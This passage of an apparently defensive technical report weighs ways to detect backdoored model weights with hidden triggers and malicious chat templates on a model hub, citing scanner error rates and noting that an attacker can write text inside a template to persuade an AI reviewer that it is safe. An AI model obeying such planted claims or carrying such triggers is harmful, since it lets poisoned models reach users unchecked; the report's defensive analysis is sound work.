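The same approach fails for weights for two reasons. First, there are far fewer exact copies. Quantizing a model at another level or fine-tuning it changes nearly every number, so checking one file reveals little about the next. Second, a person can't judge even one file. Reading eight billion weights at one per second would take more than 250 years, and the reader still wouldn't know what the model does when its input contains a trigger. A hub would need an automatic detector, and even a 1% false-alarm rate would again flag 32,700 harmless repositories.

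### AI systems as reviewers

An AI system could read templates much faster than a person, but published error rates vary widely. GPT-4o failed to detect the malicious BadTemplate templates in 92.5% of its answers. DITTO, the pickle scanner that uses a language model, missed no malicious files with one model and about a quarter of them with another.

The difference between the two tasks probably explains much of the gap. A model file rarely has a good reason to run a command, but an extra instruction in a template may be legitimate. An AI reviewer would probably do better if it also received the developer's template and a list of the differences. There don't seem to be any published error rates for this method, or for the leading models of late 2026 when they review chat templates.

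Even a low false-alarm rate produces too many false alarms if an AI reviewer checks every repository on the hub. At DITTO's best rate, 0.7%, it would wrongly flag about 22,900 repositories. If it reviewed only the 3,130 distinct templates and made mistakes at the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 22, which a person could read in under four hours.

The attacker also writes part of what the AI reviewer reads, and could use it to claim that the template is safe. The company should therefore run the reviewer without tools or credentials, and use it to explain differences or decide what a person reads first. If the text comparison finds six new lines, a person should read them even if the AI reviewer labels them harmless.
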